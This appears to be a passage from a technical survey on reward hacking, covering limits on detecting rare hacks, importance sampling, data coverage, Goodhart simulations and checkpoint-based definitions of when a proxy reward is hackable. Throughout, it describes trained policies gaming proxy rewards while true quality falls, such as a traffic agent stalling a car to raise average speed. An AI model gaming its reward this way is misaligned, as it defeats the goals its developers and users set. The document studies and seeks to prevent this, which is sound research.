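The upper limit on the probability of an unseen hack depends on which rollouts one counts. If none of the 16 rollouts that Deng and colleagues drew for a prompt contains a particular hack, its probability on that prompt could still be as high as 17%. Pooling all the rollouts in a run gives a much lower limit, but that limit applies to the average over the run. If a run has 400 steps with 250 rollouts each, a hack that appears in none of the 100,000 rollouts could still have a probability of about 1% at the last step, because only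 the last 250 rollouts come from that policy.

A low probability limits how much an output can lower the current policy's return. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, an output with a probability below 3 in 100,000 can change that return by at most 0.00003. But training can make a rare output common, and the worst-case definition includes policies that give the output every time, for which the loss can be as large as 1.

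*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) estimates how likely each test query is to elicit a given behaviour, then extrapolates from the most dangerous queries to the much larger number that a deployed model will receive. This requires test queries that resemble future ones, and enough of them for the extreme values to follow a regular curve. It also concerns more queries to the same model, whereas the worst-case question concerns other policies. The paper also mentions optimising for the rare behaviour during evaluation. For a coding reward, a designer could search for programs that pass the proxy test and fail the hidden tests, without waiting for the policy to write one. Finding such a program would confirm that the reward is hackable, but failing to find one might only mean that the search was too weak.

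### Reweighting old rollouts

Importance sampling uses existing rollouts from one policy to estimate the true return of another. Suppose policy C produced the rollouts and we want the true return of policy D. We multiply each rollout's true reward by the rollout's probability under D divided by its probability under C. In expectation, the average of these weighted rewards is D's true return. This works well if C and D are similar, but is less reliable if they are distant.

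Suppose C gives some output once in a million times, while D gives it half the time and otherwise behaves like C. The rare output has a weight of 500,000, and every other output has a weight of about 0.5. We use 100,000 rollouts of C to estimate how often D gives the rare output. About 90% of the time, the log doesn't contain it, and the estimate is 0%. About 9% of the time, the log contains it once, and the estimate is 500,000/100,000 = 5, or 500%. Over many logs, the estimates average to the correct answer of 50%, but no single estimate is close to that. The standard error is about 158 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take 100 million rollouts.

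The sample variance of the weights, the usual check on the estimate, fails too. If the rare output is missing from the log, all the weights are about 0.5, so their variance is almost zero and the estimate looks very precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that the sample variance is inherently unreliable for this reason. The average weight still reveals the problem, because it should be 1 and here it is 0.5. A common version of the method hides this discrepancy by dividing by the sum of the weights, and would estimate the probability of the rare output under D as zero.

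Chatterjee and Diaconis also derive how many samples the method needs. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of D from C is the average logarithm of the weight when the outputs come from D. If this logarithm usually stays close to its average, the required sample size is approximately

exp(KL divergence of D from C).

A divergence of 5 requires about 150 rollouts, and a divergence of 20 requires about 485 million. This formula would be misleading in the rare-output example, because the logarithm takes two very different values. For the probability of a single event, Chatterjee and Diaconis instead compare C with D restricted to that event, which here requires about a million rollouts. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, refine this into an exact condition, which in this example requires the number of rollouts to become much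 larger than a million. They also note that the estimate is exactly zero whenever the sampling policy never produces the event, which happens with the probability (1 − p)^n given above.

Small differences between policies add up over long outputs. Suppose an answer has 50 positions with two possible words at each. C chooses between them with equal probability, and D chooses one of them 90% of the time. The KL divergence is about 0.37 per position and 18.4 for the whole answer, so reweighting rollouts of C to estimate results for D needs about 98 million rollouts. The average squared weight grows even faster, by a factor of 1.64 per position. As a rule of thumb, dividing the number of C rollouts by the average squared weight gives the equivalent number of rollouts sampled directly from D. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) connects this rule to the variance of the weights. For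 answers with 20 positions, 307,000 rollouts of C would be equivalent to about 15 rollouts of D.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) describes how variance multiplies in the same way in reinforcement learning tasks with many steps. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that even after dividing by the sum of the weights, the number of episodes needed to cut the error by a constant factor can double with each added step. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* proposes comparing how often the two policies visit each state, which avoids multiplying weights along a path. This can help when a robot reaches the same room by several routes. A language model reaches each partial answer by only one sequence of tokens, so the ratio of visits equals the product of weights and the method doesn't reduce the variance.

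### How much data would cover all policies

Offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from a fixed dataset without further interaction, has studied the same problem under the name of data coverage. For a policy π, find the action that π takes most often relative to its frequency in the data. The coverage coefficient is that ratio:

C(π) is the largest value, over all states s and actions a, of the frequency of a in s under π divided by the frequency of a in s in the data.

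If the data come from checkpoint 2 in the table above, the policy that always answers fully has a coefficient of 1/0.4 = 2.5. A policy that always gives an output that checkpoint 2 produces one time in a million has a coefficient of a million.

*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) analyses methods that need a single limit on this ratio for every possible policy, a condition called all-policy coverage. The amount of data that the methods' guarantees require grows in proportion to the limit. For one prompt with K possible outputs, the limit can't be lower than K, because the rarest output makes up at most 1/K of the data. With 10^50 outputs, no dataset provides useful all-policy coverage.

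Even a learner that chooses its own data can need exponentially many samples to find a rare exception. Chen and Jiang consider a tree in which an agent picks one of A branches at each of H steps and receives a reward only at the end. Every endpoint gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, except for one that does so with probability 1/2 + ε. Finding that endpoint takes on the order of A^H/ε² samples. A language model's outputs form the same kind of tree, with a token at each branch and a complete answer at each endpoint. Finding one answer with an unusually low true reward is the same problem with the sign reversed.

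This result assumes that the endpoints have nothing in common. Chen and Jiang also show that coverage can be manageable when many observations arise from a few hidden states, as when many images show the same position in a maze. If a language model's answers fell into 1,000 kinds, and all answers of a kind had the same proxy and true rewards, labelling a few of each kind would be enough. A reward hack may break the assumption that answers of a kind share the same rewards, because whoever defines the kinds can mistake the hack for an ordinary good answer and group the two together.

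Single-policy coverage requires a limit on the coefficient C(π) only for the policy of interest. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, show that this can be enough to find a good policy. In their simplest setting, with one state and N samples, their method falls short of any policy π that the data cover by at most roughly √(C(π)/N), ignoring constants and logarithms. With 100,000 samples, this bound is 0.005 for a coefficient of 2.5. For a coefficient of a million it is more than 3, which is uninformative because rewards between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

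The method discounts actions that appear only a few times in the data by subtracting a penalty that shrinks as an action appears more often. Rashidinejad and colleagues explain why this is necessary with an example in which one action always gives a reward of 0.5 and several alternatives each give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Without the penalty, an alternative that appears only once and happens to give 1 would be selected because it has the highest average.

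The same precaution applies when searching a log for the largest drop in true reward. If a fallible judge labelled each of thousands of outputs only once, the search will tend to turn up labelling errors. The estimated worst loss can therefore be too high because of noise, or too low because some outputs never appeared in the log.

One could also design an exploration phase to cover all policies from the start. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that collects data before anyone specifies the reward. For each state and time step, it trains policies to reach that state at that time by temporarily rewarding arrival. It then makes those policies act at random once they arrive, and collects data by running all of them equally often. From this data, it can compute a nearly optimal policy for any reward.

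With S states, A actions, episodes of H steps and a permitted error of ε, collecting enough data to learn a good policy for any reward takes on the order of S²A/ε² episodes, multiplied by a power of H. Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the S² factor. Learning a good policy for a single known reward takes on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes, so covering every reward takes about S times as many, or about 1,000 times as many in an environment with 1,000 states. For a language model, A is astronomically large if a complete answer counts as one action. If each token counts as an action, S is astronomically large instead, because every partial answer is a separate state.

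Fewer samples are needed if the designer can list the possible true rewards in advance. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cites an algorithm for this case whose sample requirement grows with the number of states, S, instead of S², and with only the logarithm of the number of rewards on the list. The requirement still depends on the number of actions.

Jin and colleagues allow the algorithm to ignore states that no policy can reach with more than a tiny probability, because such states can't affect any policy's return by much. An output that the current policy gives one time in a million can't be ignored on these grounds, because another policy can give it every time.

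### Why checkpoints are not a random sample

If 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of policies contained no inversion, the 3/n rule would put the share of inversions among all pairs below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. The rule does not apply to the 1,770 pairs that 60 checkpoints from one run form, because the optimiser produced each checkpoint by adjusting the previous one to raise the proxy return, so the pairs are neither independent nor randomly drawn. For questions about what a training recipe tends to produce, the whole run may count as a single observation. Even a random sample would limit only how common inversions are, and a rare inversion can still be very harmful.

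The optimiser also affects which outputs appear in the log. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example using REINFORCE, a basic algorithm that makes high-reward outputs more likely. The example has one prompt and a starting model that needs at most six attempts on average to produce the highest-reward output. During training, the average reward rises at every step, yet the probability of that output first falls to an exponentially small value. The reward then stays on a long plateau until the output becomes common again. This happens even with exact gradients, so sampling noise is not the cause, and it still happens with a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

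If the reward in this example is a proxy and the output with the highest proxy reward is a hack, a run that stops on the plateau will have few or no recent rollouts of the hack. A longer run with the same settings would eventually produce it almost every time. The starting model produces the hack often enough for a small sample to catch it, so a few hundred labelled rollouts from it could be more informative than millions from the plateau. Huang and colleagues built their example to prove that this can happen, and it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary language-model runs.

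### Whether all policies matter

One objection is that a developer deploys only one model and can estimate its true return by sampling from it, so nobody needs to know about all policies. With 1,000 labelled rollouts and a pass-or-fail true reward, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, however many other policies exist. Offline reinforcement learning has also moved away from requiring data that covers all policies. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) argues against this requirement with an example in which a good action is common in the data and a bad one is rare. The good action is easy to find, but meeting the requirement would still take data on policies that choose the bad one, even though nobody wants to use them.

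Skalse and colleagues accept much of this reply. They suggest counting an inversion only if the loss of true return exceeds some threshold, and weighting inversions by how likely an optimiser is to encounter them. They are less willing to ignore simple behaviours with low proxy return and high true return. Training may find these behaviours early, which would lead developers to trust the proxy. Further training may then produce behaviour with higher proxy return but lower true return.

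The reply is right about evaluating a finished model, but it doesn't support any claim about the proxy in general. A good result for one checkpoint applies to that checkpoint and to policies close enough to it for reweighting to work. It doesn't show that the proxy is safe to optimise further or to use with another starting model.

The comparison with offline reinforcement learning is also weaker than it looks, because an offline algorithm can stay with actions that the data cover. In an ordinary training run, the optimiser moves towards whatever the proxy scores highly, including outputs that earlier rollouts hardly covered. Single-policy coverage would help predict the outcome only if the data covered the policy that training will reach, and nobody knows that policy in advance. A claim that avoids the worst-case problem therefore has to state which policies it applies to, or at least the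 starting model, training method and budget that would produce them. If someone later doubles the number of steps, the old data may not cover the new model.

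## Simulations: how often a hackable proxy lowers the true return

Maximising a hackable proxy does not always lower the true return. To find out how often it does, researchers can use simulated problems small enough to solve exactly, with a true reward they choose themselves. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues did this for thousands of randomly generated proxies in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the paper, it means that the true return first rises and then falls as optimisation of the proxy increases.

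### Environments, proxies and optimisation pressure

The simulations used four kinds of environment:

- **Gridworlds:** The agent moves one square at a time, or waits, on a square grid between 2 and 14 squares wide. The episode ends in either of two opposite corners.
- **Cliff:** The agent crosses a smaller grid with a cliff along the bottom row. Each move next to the cliff has a 50% chance of sending it over the edge.
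- **Random problems:** There are between 2 and 512 states and two to four actions, and chance determines where each action leads.
- **Trees:** Each action leads down one of two branches. Half of the endpoints end the episode and the others return the agent to the root.

For each problem, the researchers drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward at random, and set between 10% and 90% of the values to zero. They then mixed the two rewards to make ten proxies:

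proxy = (1 − t) × (true reward) + t × (second reward)

If a square has a true reward of −0.2 and a second reward of −0.8, the proxy at t = 0.5 gives it −0.5. The proxy is close to the true reward when t is small and depends little on it when t is large.

Karwowski and colleagues solved separately for a policy at each of 27 levels of optimisation pressure, set by a number α, rather than running a learning algorithm and saving its checkpoints. The first of their two methods adds a bonus of α times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The second computes the best proxy return still attainable after each action and picks actions with probability proportional to exp(that return/α). If two actions lead to returns of 1 and 0, the second method picks the better one 73% of the time at α = 1 and more than 99% of the time at α = 0.2. With either method, behaviour ranges from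 nearly random at very large α to optimal for the proxy at very small α.

To measure the loss, the researchers rescaled the true return so that the worst possible policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The normalised drop height is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure. If the true return rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and then falls to 0.7, the drop height is 0.1.

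This measure suits exact calculations better than training logs. A log doesn't show the worst and best possible returns, which are needed to rescale the true return. Noisy estimates can also create an apparent drop when the true return hasn't changed. The measure also misses runs in which the true return never improves. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), the proxy reward of a legal reasoning model rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while its true reward stayed around zero, so the drop height of that run is zero apart from noise.

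### How often the true return fell

The experiment produced 30,400 data points, each for one proxy and one method of applying pressure. The true return dropped in 19.3% of them.

Karwowski and colleagues don't report how many of their reward pairs were hackable, but we can infer from the open-set theorem that almost all were. A mixture of the true reward and an unrelated random reward will almost never rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The exceptions are proxies that give the random reward no weight and some tiny problems in which most of the rewards are zero. We therefore can't use hackability to identify the fifth of cases that lost true return.

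The 19.3% depends on how the researchers built the proxies. If they had chosen more proxies close to the true reward, they would probably have found fewer drops. The data points are also not independent, because each true reward appears with ten related proxies. The figure counts every drop, however small, and small drops were much more common than large ones.

### Why the true return turns

Karwowski and colleagues explain the drops geometrically. Suppose a model answers a single prompt with a refusal, a short answer or a long answer, and the proxy rewards for these are 0, 1 and 2. The visit counts are then the probabilities of the three responses, so the possible policies form a triangle with the three deterministic policies at its corners. In larger problems, the visit counts form a polytope, the equivalent flat-faced shape in more dimensions, and its corners are again deterministic policies.

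A return is a weighted sum of visit counts, so moving through the triangle in a fixed direction changes each return at a constant rate. Steepest ascent moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest for the distance travelled. Starting from equal probabilities, it shifts probability from refusals to long answers and leaves short answers at one third. When refusals reach zero, the path meets an edge of the triangle and can't continue in the same direction. Only replacing short answers with long ones can now raise the proxy return, so the path turns and follows the edge to the corner where every answer is long.

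The path depends only on the proxy. Whether the true return rises or falls along it depends on the true reward:

| True reward for refusal, short answer, long answer | Angle to the proxy | True return at the start | True return at the edge | True return at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 3 | 11° | 1.33 | 2.33 | 3 |
| 0, 2, 1 | 60° | 1 | 1.33 | 1 |
| 1, 0, 2 | 60° | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |

All three true rewards are hackable with this proxy, but only the second loses true return, because it values short answers above long ones.

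The angle in the table is the projected angle, which Karwowski and colleagues use to measure how far apart two rewards are. For a single prompt, it is the angle between the two lists of rewards after subtracting each list's average. The proxy becomes (−1, 0, 1) and the second true reward becomes (−1, 1, 0). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/2, so the angle is 60°. In problems with many steps, the projection also removes any potential shaping. Two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on the set of all policies exactly when the angle is zero.

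If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90° and the path starts inside the polytope, the true return always rises along the first segment. After the path meets a boundary, the true return can fall only if this angle is larger than the angle between the proxy and a line perpendicular to that boundary. In the example, the proxy is 30° from the perpendicular, so the true return cannot fall along this edge if the true reward is 11° from the proxy, but it might if the true reward is 60° away.

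The projected angle thus limits when a drop is possible but doesn't determine whether one happens. This fits a further experiment on random problems, in which larger angles went with larger drops. The angle explained only about 8% of the variation in drop height, so it would have been little help in predicting the drop for a particular proxy.

In a problem with more states, the path meets many boundaries and turns at each one. Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. The path therefore points less and less in the proxy's direction, and they conclude that the true return becomes more likely to drop as optimisation continues.

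The two methods of applying pressure only approximate this path. In the example, both methods give the same policies, which cut the corner of the path instead of turning sharply. With true rewards of 0, 2 and 1, the true return peaks at about 1.15 instead of 1.33, so the normalised drop height is 0.08 instead of 0.17. The size of the drop therefore depends on the route, even when the start, the end and both rewards are the same.

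### Stopping before the turn

If the projected angle is at most θ, there is a rule for stopping before any drop. At each step, one compares the rise in proxy return with the distance that the visit counts have moved, and stops before the first step for which

(rise in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) × (length of the projected proxy).

When this inequality holds, the step points so far away from the proxy that at least one true reward within the angle θ would fall. When it doesn't hold, no such reward can fall. (The paper's pseudocode prints the inequality the wrong way round.)

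In the example, the projected proxy (−1, 0, 1) has a length of 1.41. The proxy return rises by 1.41 per unit of distance on the first segment and by 0.71 on the second. For θ = 60°, the threshold is 1.22, so the rule stops at the edge. If the true rewards are 0, 2 and 1, stopping there keeps the true return at its peak of 1.33. If they are 1, 0 and 2, the true return would have risen from 1.33 to 2 on the second segment. The rule stops at the same point in both cases because the angle is the same.

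In the simulations, where the researchers could calculate the angle exactly, the rule prevented every drop. But it also gave up a lot of true return. With the entropy method, the losses were:

| Environment | Average true return lost | Median true return lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random problems | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworlds, random rewards | 29% | 21% |
| Gridworlds, one penalty-free path | 41% | 36% |
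| Cliff | 44% | 44% |

Stopping early raised the true return by as much as 62% in some cases and lost nearly all of it in others. About four-fifths of the proxies caused no drop in true return, so stopping early on those could only reduce it or leave it unchanged. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a related criticism of early stopping in language-model training, which is that it limits all progress on the proxy, whether or not that progress comes from hacking.

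Karwowski and colleagues recommend the rule only where avoiding a drop matters more than performance. They also sketch a less wasteful procedure. Whenever the rule's stopping condition is met, the procedure collects more information about the true reward, improves the proxy and continues with a smaller θ. It eventually reaches the best policy for the true reward if the improved proxies come with valid bounds that shrink towards zero.

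### Where the bound on the angle would come from

The rule depends on the true reward only through θ, which a training run doesn't provide. Even a log of true returns may not narrow the range of possible angles. The earlier true rewards X and Y both fit the same log perfectly, but X is at 0° to the proxy and Y is at about 55°. Other true rewards that fit the log give every angle up to just below 90°. A log of only proxy scores is even less informative. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) notes that the usual training charts, which plot the reward and the KL divergence from the starting model, don't show when true quality starts to fall.

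Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or by comparing the proxy directly with expert judgements. Labelled rollouts from the current policy are a poor basis for this comparison, because they mostly contain what the policy already does, whereas the projected angle gives every action in every state equal weight. In the comments on their LessWrong post, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, one of the researchers accepted that two rewards can agree closely on the behaviour seen so far and still be separated by a large angle, and said that many of the numbers the method needs are hard to approximate.

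The alignment researcher John Wentworth made a more basic objection in the same discussion. If a proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, the option with the highest proxy value has a true value within 2ε of the best available. He argued that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation", because the harm comes from situations where the proxy stops resembling the goal at all. His example is a bounty on dead snakes that led people to farm snakes.

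A small angle does not rule out such a situation. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 possible outputs, half with a true reward of 1 and half with a true reward of 0. The proxy matches the true reward except on one of the zero-reward outputs, which it scores 2. The projected angle is only about 7°, but a policy that maximises the proxy always gives that output and has a true return of 0.

With the right bound on the angle, the stopping rule handles this case well. Steepest ascent first removes the other bad outputs, which raises the true return to 0.996, and the rule then stops the ascent. But if the developer believes the angle is at most 3°, the rule doesn't stop the ascent and the true return falls to zero. With a million outputs, the actual angle is about 0.23°, and any bound below about 0.11° leads to the same failure. The developer therefore needs to know the angle more precisely as the number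 of outputs grows.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way a small error can cause severe harm. In its main example, the proxy gives a small reward for a step that is useful only because it leads to the goal, and the policy with the highest average proxy reward never leaves that step. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, focus on the distribution of the proxy's errors instead of the angle. They prove that whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful depends on how common very large errors are (the tail of the distribution). Their analysis assumes that the errors are independent of the goal, an assumption that *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) removes. A log that lacks rare outputs can't reveal the tail either.

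### Larger simulations with hand-made proxies

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had earlier tested nine proxies that resemble mistakes a designer might make. They trained neural networks to control traffic, set COVID restrictions, dose insulin and play an Atari game. For five of the proxies, more capable agents got a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward. In one traffic simulation, the true reward increases with shorter commutes, while the proxy increases with higher average speed. Small networks let a car merge onto the highway, but larger ones stopped it on the ramp, which kept the other cars moving fast and left its passengers stuck.

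In four of the five cases, the true reward fell abruptly once the network passed a certain size, so the trend from smaller networks would not have predicted the drop. Pan and colleagues also found that the proxy and true rewards usually had a strong positive correlation across rollouts, even for agents that hacked the proxy. The correlation was lower at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward than early in training, but it was still high, so correlation on rollouts cannot replace a bound on the angle.

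They also tried to detect hacking without the true reward, by measuring how differently a policy acts from a trusted one. Each of their three detectors scored below 60% on at least one of five tasks, where guessing would score 50%.

The researchers designed the proxies to study hacking, so five out of nine is not an estimate of how common it is. The figure also depends on what counts as the true reward. In the insulin case, the proxy measures the patient's health risk and the true reward is the cost of treatment to a patient with little money, so the "hack" is a treatment that is safer but more expensive.

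More importantly for training runs, Pan and colleagues mostly compared networks of different sizes, not checkpoints of one run. The exception is an Atari proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The summary table lists this proxy as causing no misalignment across model sizes, but the true reward first rose and then fell as the number of training steps increased.

### From small problems to language models

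The geometric account assumes that training roughly follows steepest ascent through the space of visit counts. A commenter on *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* doubted that reinforcement learning on language models does anything similar. Huang and colleagues' REINFORCE example supports this doubt. With a single prompt, steepest ascent would raise the probability of the highest-reward output at every step, but REINFORCE first makes that output exponentially rare.

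Language models also start training much closer to the polytope's boundaries. The simulated policies begin near random behaviour, well inside the polytope, and the true return is guaranteed to rise until the path first meets a boundary. A pretrained model gives almost all of its possible outputs a probability close to zero, so it starts next to a huge number of boundaries. Steepest ascent would meet one almost immediately, and the guarantee would cover almost none of the training. The stopping rule would also be difficult to apply, because it requires the distance between the visit counts of successive policies, and rollouts give a very noisy estimate of that distance when the same output rarely appears twice.

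The simulated rate of 19.3% could be too high for language models, because the simulations always reach the best policy for the proxy, including any exploit, whereas a language-model run may end before it reaches one. The rate could also be too low, because the errors in the simulated proxies are random, while a learned reward model can have a consistent bias, such as a preference for long answers, that training can exploit on every prompt. Karwowski and colleagues found no significant relationship between the number of states and the drop height, but their problems were many orders of magnitude smaller than the output space of a language model.

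## Definitions limited to the checkpoints and updates of a run

A claim limited to the policies a run produced is much easier to check than a bound on the projected angle, because the run's data cover those policies.

In the earlier example, a model can respond to a prompt with a refusal, a short answer or a long answer, for proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2. The true rewards are now 0, 3 and 1, so the proxy wrongly ranks long answers above short ones. The model starts with equal probabilities for all three responses. Training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(η × proxy reward) and rescales the results to sum to 1, with η growing as training continues. This method, called exponential reweighting, produces the same policies in a one-step problem as the two methods of Karwowski and colleagues.

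| Checkpoint | Ratio of refusals, short and long answers | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1 : 1.5 : 2.25 | 1.26 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1 : 3 : 9 | 1.62 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 1 : 4 : 16 | 1.71 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1 : 10 : 100 | 1.89 | 1.17 |

The true return peaks at about 1.43 between checkpoints 2 and 3. After checkpoint 5 it keeps falling towards 1, the value of always giving the long answer.

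### Inversions among saved checkpoints

The simplest local definition applies the original one to a finite list of checkpoints. The rewards are hackable on the list if it contains two checkpoints A and B that form an inversion, meaning P(A) < P(B) and T(A) > T(B).

Testing whether the rewards are hackable on a list of checkpoints requires estimating both returns for every checkpoint, preferably on the same prompts. The rewards are hackable if at least one pair of checkpoints is an inversion, and not hackable otherwise.

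A run that stops before the true return's peak of 1.43 contains no inversion, however many checkpoints are saved, because the proxy and true returns both rise throughout. If the run continues to checkpoint 5, checkpoints 2 and 5 form an inversion. The result also depends on which checkpoints are included. Checkpoints 1 and 3 alone do not form an inversion, although the true return has already passed its peak by checkpoint 3.

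The realised drop measures how much true return a run lost. It is the largest value of

T(A) − T(B), where A comes before B and P(A) < P(B),

or zero if there is no such loss. For the five checkpoints above it is 0.25, from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5. If one had saved only the first and last checkpoints, it would be 0.16.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, consider only two policies, one trained on the proxy and a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. Their method repairs a hand-written proxy in rounds. In each round, it trains a policy on the current proxy, collects preferences between that policy's episodes and the reference policy's, and uses these preferences to learn a correction to the proxy. They prove that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, the repaired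 reward and the true reward are unhackable on these two policies.

The proof uses the regret of an episode, which is how much return its actions give up compared with the best available ones. The trained policy is optimal for the repaired reward, so its episodes have zero regret under that reward, and no reference episode can have less. The repaired reward agrees with all the collected preferences, which the proof assumes follow true regret. The trained policy's episodes therefore have no more true regret than the reference policy's, which means its true return is at least as high. Its repaired return is also at least as high, so the two policies cannot form an inversion.

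This argument requires noiseless preferences, a comparison of every possible pair of episodes, and training that finds the optimal policy. In the experiments, the simulated preferences were noisy and depended on total reward instead of regret, and training was not guaranteed to reach an optimum. The repaired rewards still produced policies that beat the reference policy in all four environments.

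Even when the theorem applies, it only establishes that the trained policy is no worse than the reference policy. Checkpoint 3 would pass with checkpoint 1 as the reference. The result also doesn't cover further training. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues optimised their repaired rewards for longer, performance held up or improved in traffic control and pandemic planning but eventually deteriorated in insulin dosing.

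### Inversions above a minimum size

Sampling can't distinguish a true return that stayed level from one that fell by a tiny amount, so it can rarely rule out every inversion. It can rule out large ones. With a margin of ε, the threshold that Skalse and colleagues suggested becomes

P(A) < P(B) and T(A) − T(B) > ε.

With ε = 0.1, the move from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 3 is not an ε-inversion, because it loses only 0.04, but the move from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 5 is. Showing that a list contains no ε-inversion requires estimates precise enough to rule out a loss above ε for every pair in which the proxy return rises. Suppose two checkpoints each pass the same share of 163 coding tasks. If their answers are treated as independent, the difference has a standard error of up to 5.5 percentage points, so the true pass rate could still have fallen by about nine points. This result can rule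 out a drop of ten points but not one of five.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* puts a margin on both returns. Applied to rewards, this version requires

P(B) − P(A) > ε and T(A) − T(B) > ε.

Among all policies in the example, the largest loss of true return in an inversion is almost 2.5. It occurs when a model switches from always giving short answers to giving long answers slightly more than half the time and refusing the rest of the time. The proxy return hardly rises, so the two-sided definition doesn't count this switch. It does count a switch from 75% short answers and 25% refusals to only long answers, which raises the proxy return by 1.25 and lowers the true return by 1.25. No pair of policies has both a larger proxy gain and a larger true loss.

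A shared margin makes sense only if both returns use the same units. Doubling every proxy reward doubles the proxy gain without changing the proxy's ranking of policies. Rewards on different scales need either separate margins or conversion to a common scale.

The paper's own definition, ε-exploitability, concerns errors in a world model. It compares two world models with the same reward, so returns under both are in the same units. The models are ε-exploitable if one policy's return exceeds another's by more than ε under the first model but falls short of it by more than ε under the second. The paper derives a safe horizon within which this cannot happen.

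Let δ be the largest amount by which the two models' predictions differ, measured as the difference in the probability they give to any set of next states after the same action. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so it is 10 for γ = 0.9. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the models are not ε-exploitable on any set of policies as long as the effective horizon is at most

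H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, this gives a safe horizon of 11, which is enough for a discount factor of γ = 0.9. A discount factor of 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100, so the world model would need to be about 100 times as accurate to give the same guarantee.

The proof starts from a known bound, B, on how far any policy's return can differ between the two models. An ε-inversion requires the difference between two policies' returns to change by more than 2ε from one model to the other. Each policy can contribute at most B to that change, so an ε-inversion is impossible if B is at most ε. Solving B = ε for the horizon gives the formula.

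The limit is often far above the largest actual inversion. In one worked example with γ = 0.9, the largest inversion was 0.66 and the limit was 8.79. In another, the largest inversion was 4.35 and the limit was 8.52. A two-state environment constructed in the paper reaches the limit exactly, so no tighter formula can hold for every environment with the same δ and γ.

Only part of this argument carries over to rewards. If the proxy and true returns differ by at most B for every policy on a list, the list contains no inversion larger than B on both sides. But the formula for the safe horizon covers mistaken predictions about the next state, not mistaken rewards. A model that answers one prompt has an effective horizon of 1. Since H is always greater than 1, the theorem applied to rewards would guarantee safety for any δ, yet the proxy in the example allows inversions of up to 1.25 whatever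 the discount factor.

### Single updates

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, define reward hacking for one policy update. An update from policy A to policy B induces reward hacking if

P(B) > P(A) and T(B) < T(A).

The test requires the proxy return and the true return immediately before and after the update. If the proxy return did not rise, or the true return did not fall, the update was not a case of hacking.

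A run can have an inversion between two checkpoints even if no single update raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. Suppose one update raises the proxy return by 0.3 and the true return by 0.1, and the next lowers the proxy return by 0.1 and the true return by 0.3. Together they raise the proxy return by 0.2 and lower the true return by 0.2. If the proxy return rises at every update, an inversion requires at least one update that lowers the true return while raising the proxy return, because the true return can't fall overall unless some update lowers it.

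The effect of a single update is hard to measure because it is so small. If the pass rate falls by 30 percentage points over 600 updates, the average change per update is 0.05 points. Measuring that change with a standard error of 0.025 points takes about 8 million labelled rollouts from each of the policies before and after the update. Reweighting rollouts from the earlier policy can give the same precision with roughly 1,000 labelled rollouts, if the weights typically differ from 1 by only 1%.

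Opryshko and colleagues use a related test to prevent hacking during training. Their learner trains on a buffer of past transitions, each recording a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Before adding a new transition, the method makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the transition and one without. It then estimates the return of each resulting policy, using a learned reward model and a learned value function that it freezes during the comparison. If including the transition lowers the estimated return, the method discards it.

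If the estimate is within ε of the true return for both copies, the policy that results from accepting a transition is at most 2ε worse than the one that results from leaving it out. This guarantee compares the two forecasts with each other, not with the policy before the update, so the method can accept a transition while the true return falls if data already in the buffer push both copies towards a hack.

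In seven simulated tasks, the method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. In one task, the agent is supposed to push a box up, but a faulty cell rewards it for moving the box down. The evaluator needed initial data without hacks, and otherwise the method did no better than ordinary training. When the researchers removed the check and trained on a reward model fitted to the initial data, the resulting agent also matched the learner trained on the true reward in five tasks. The check mattered in the tasks where the fitted reward model had errors.

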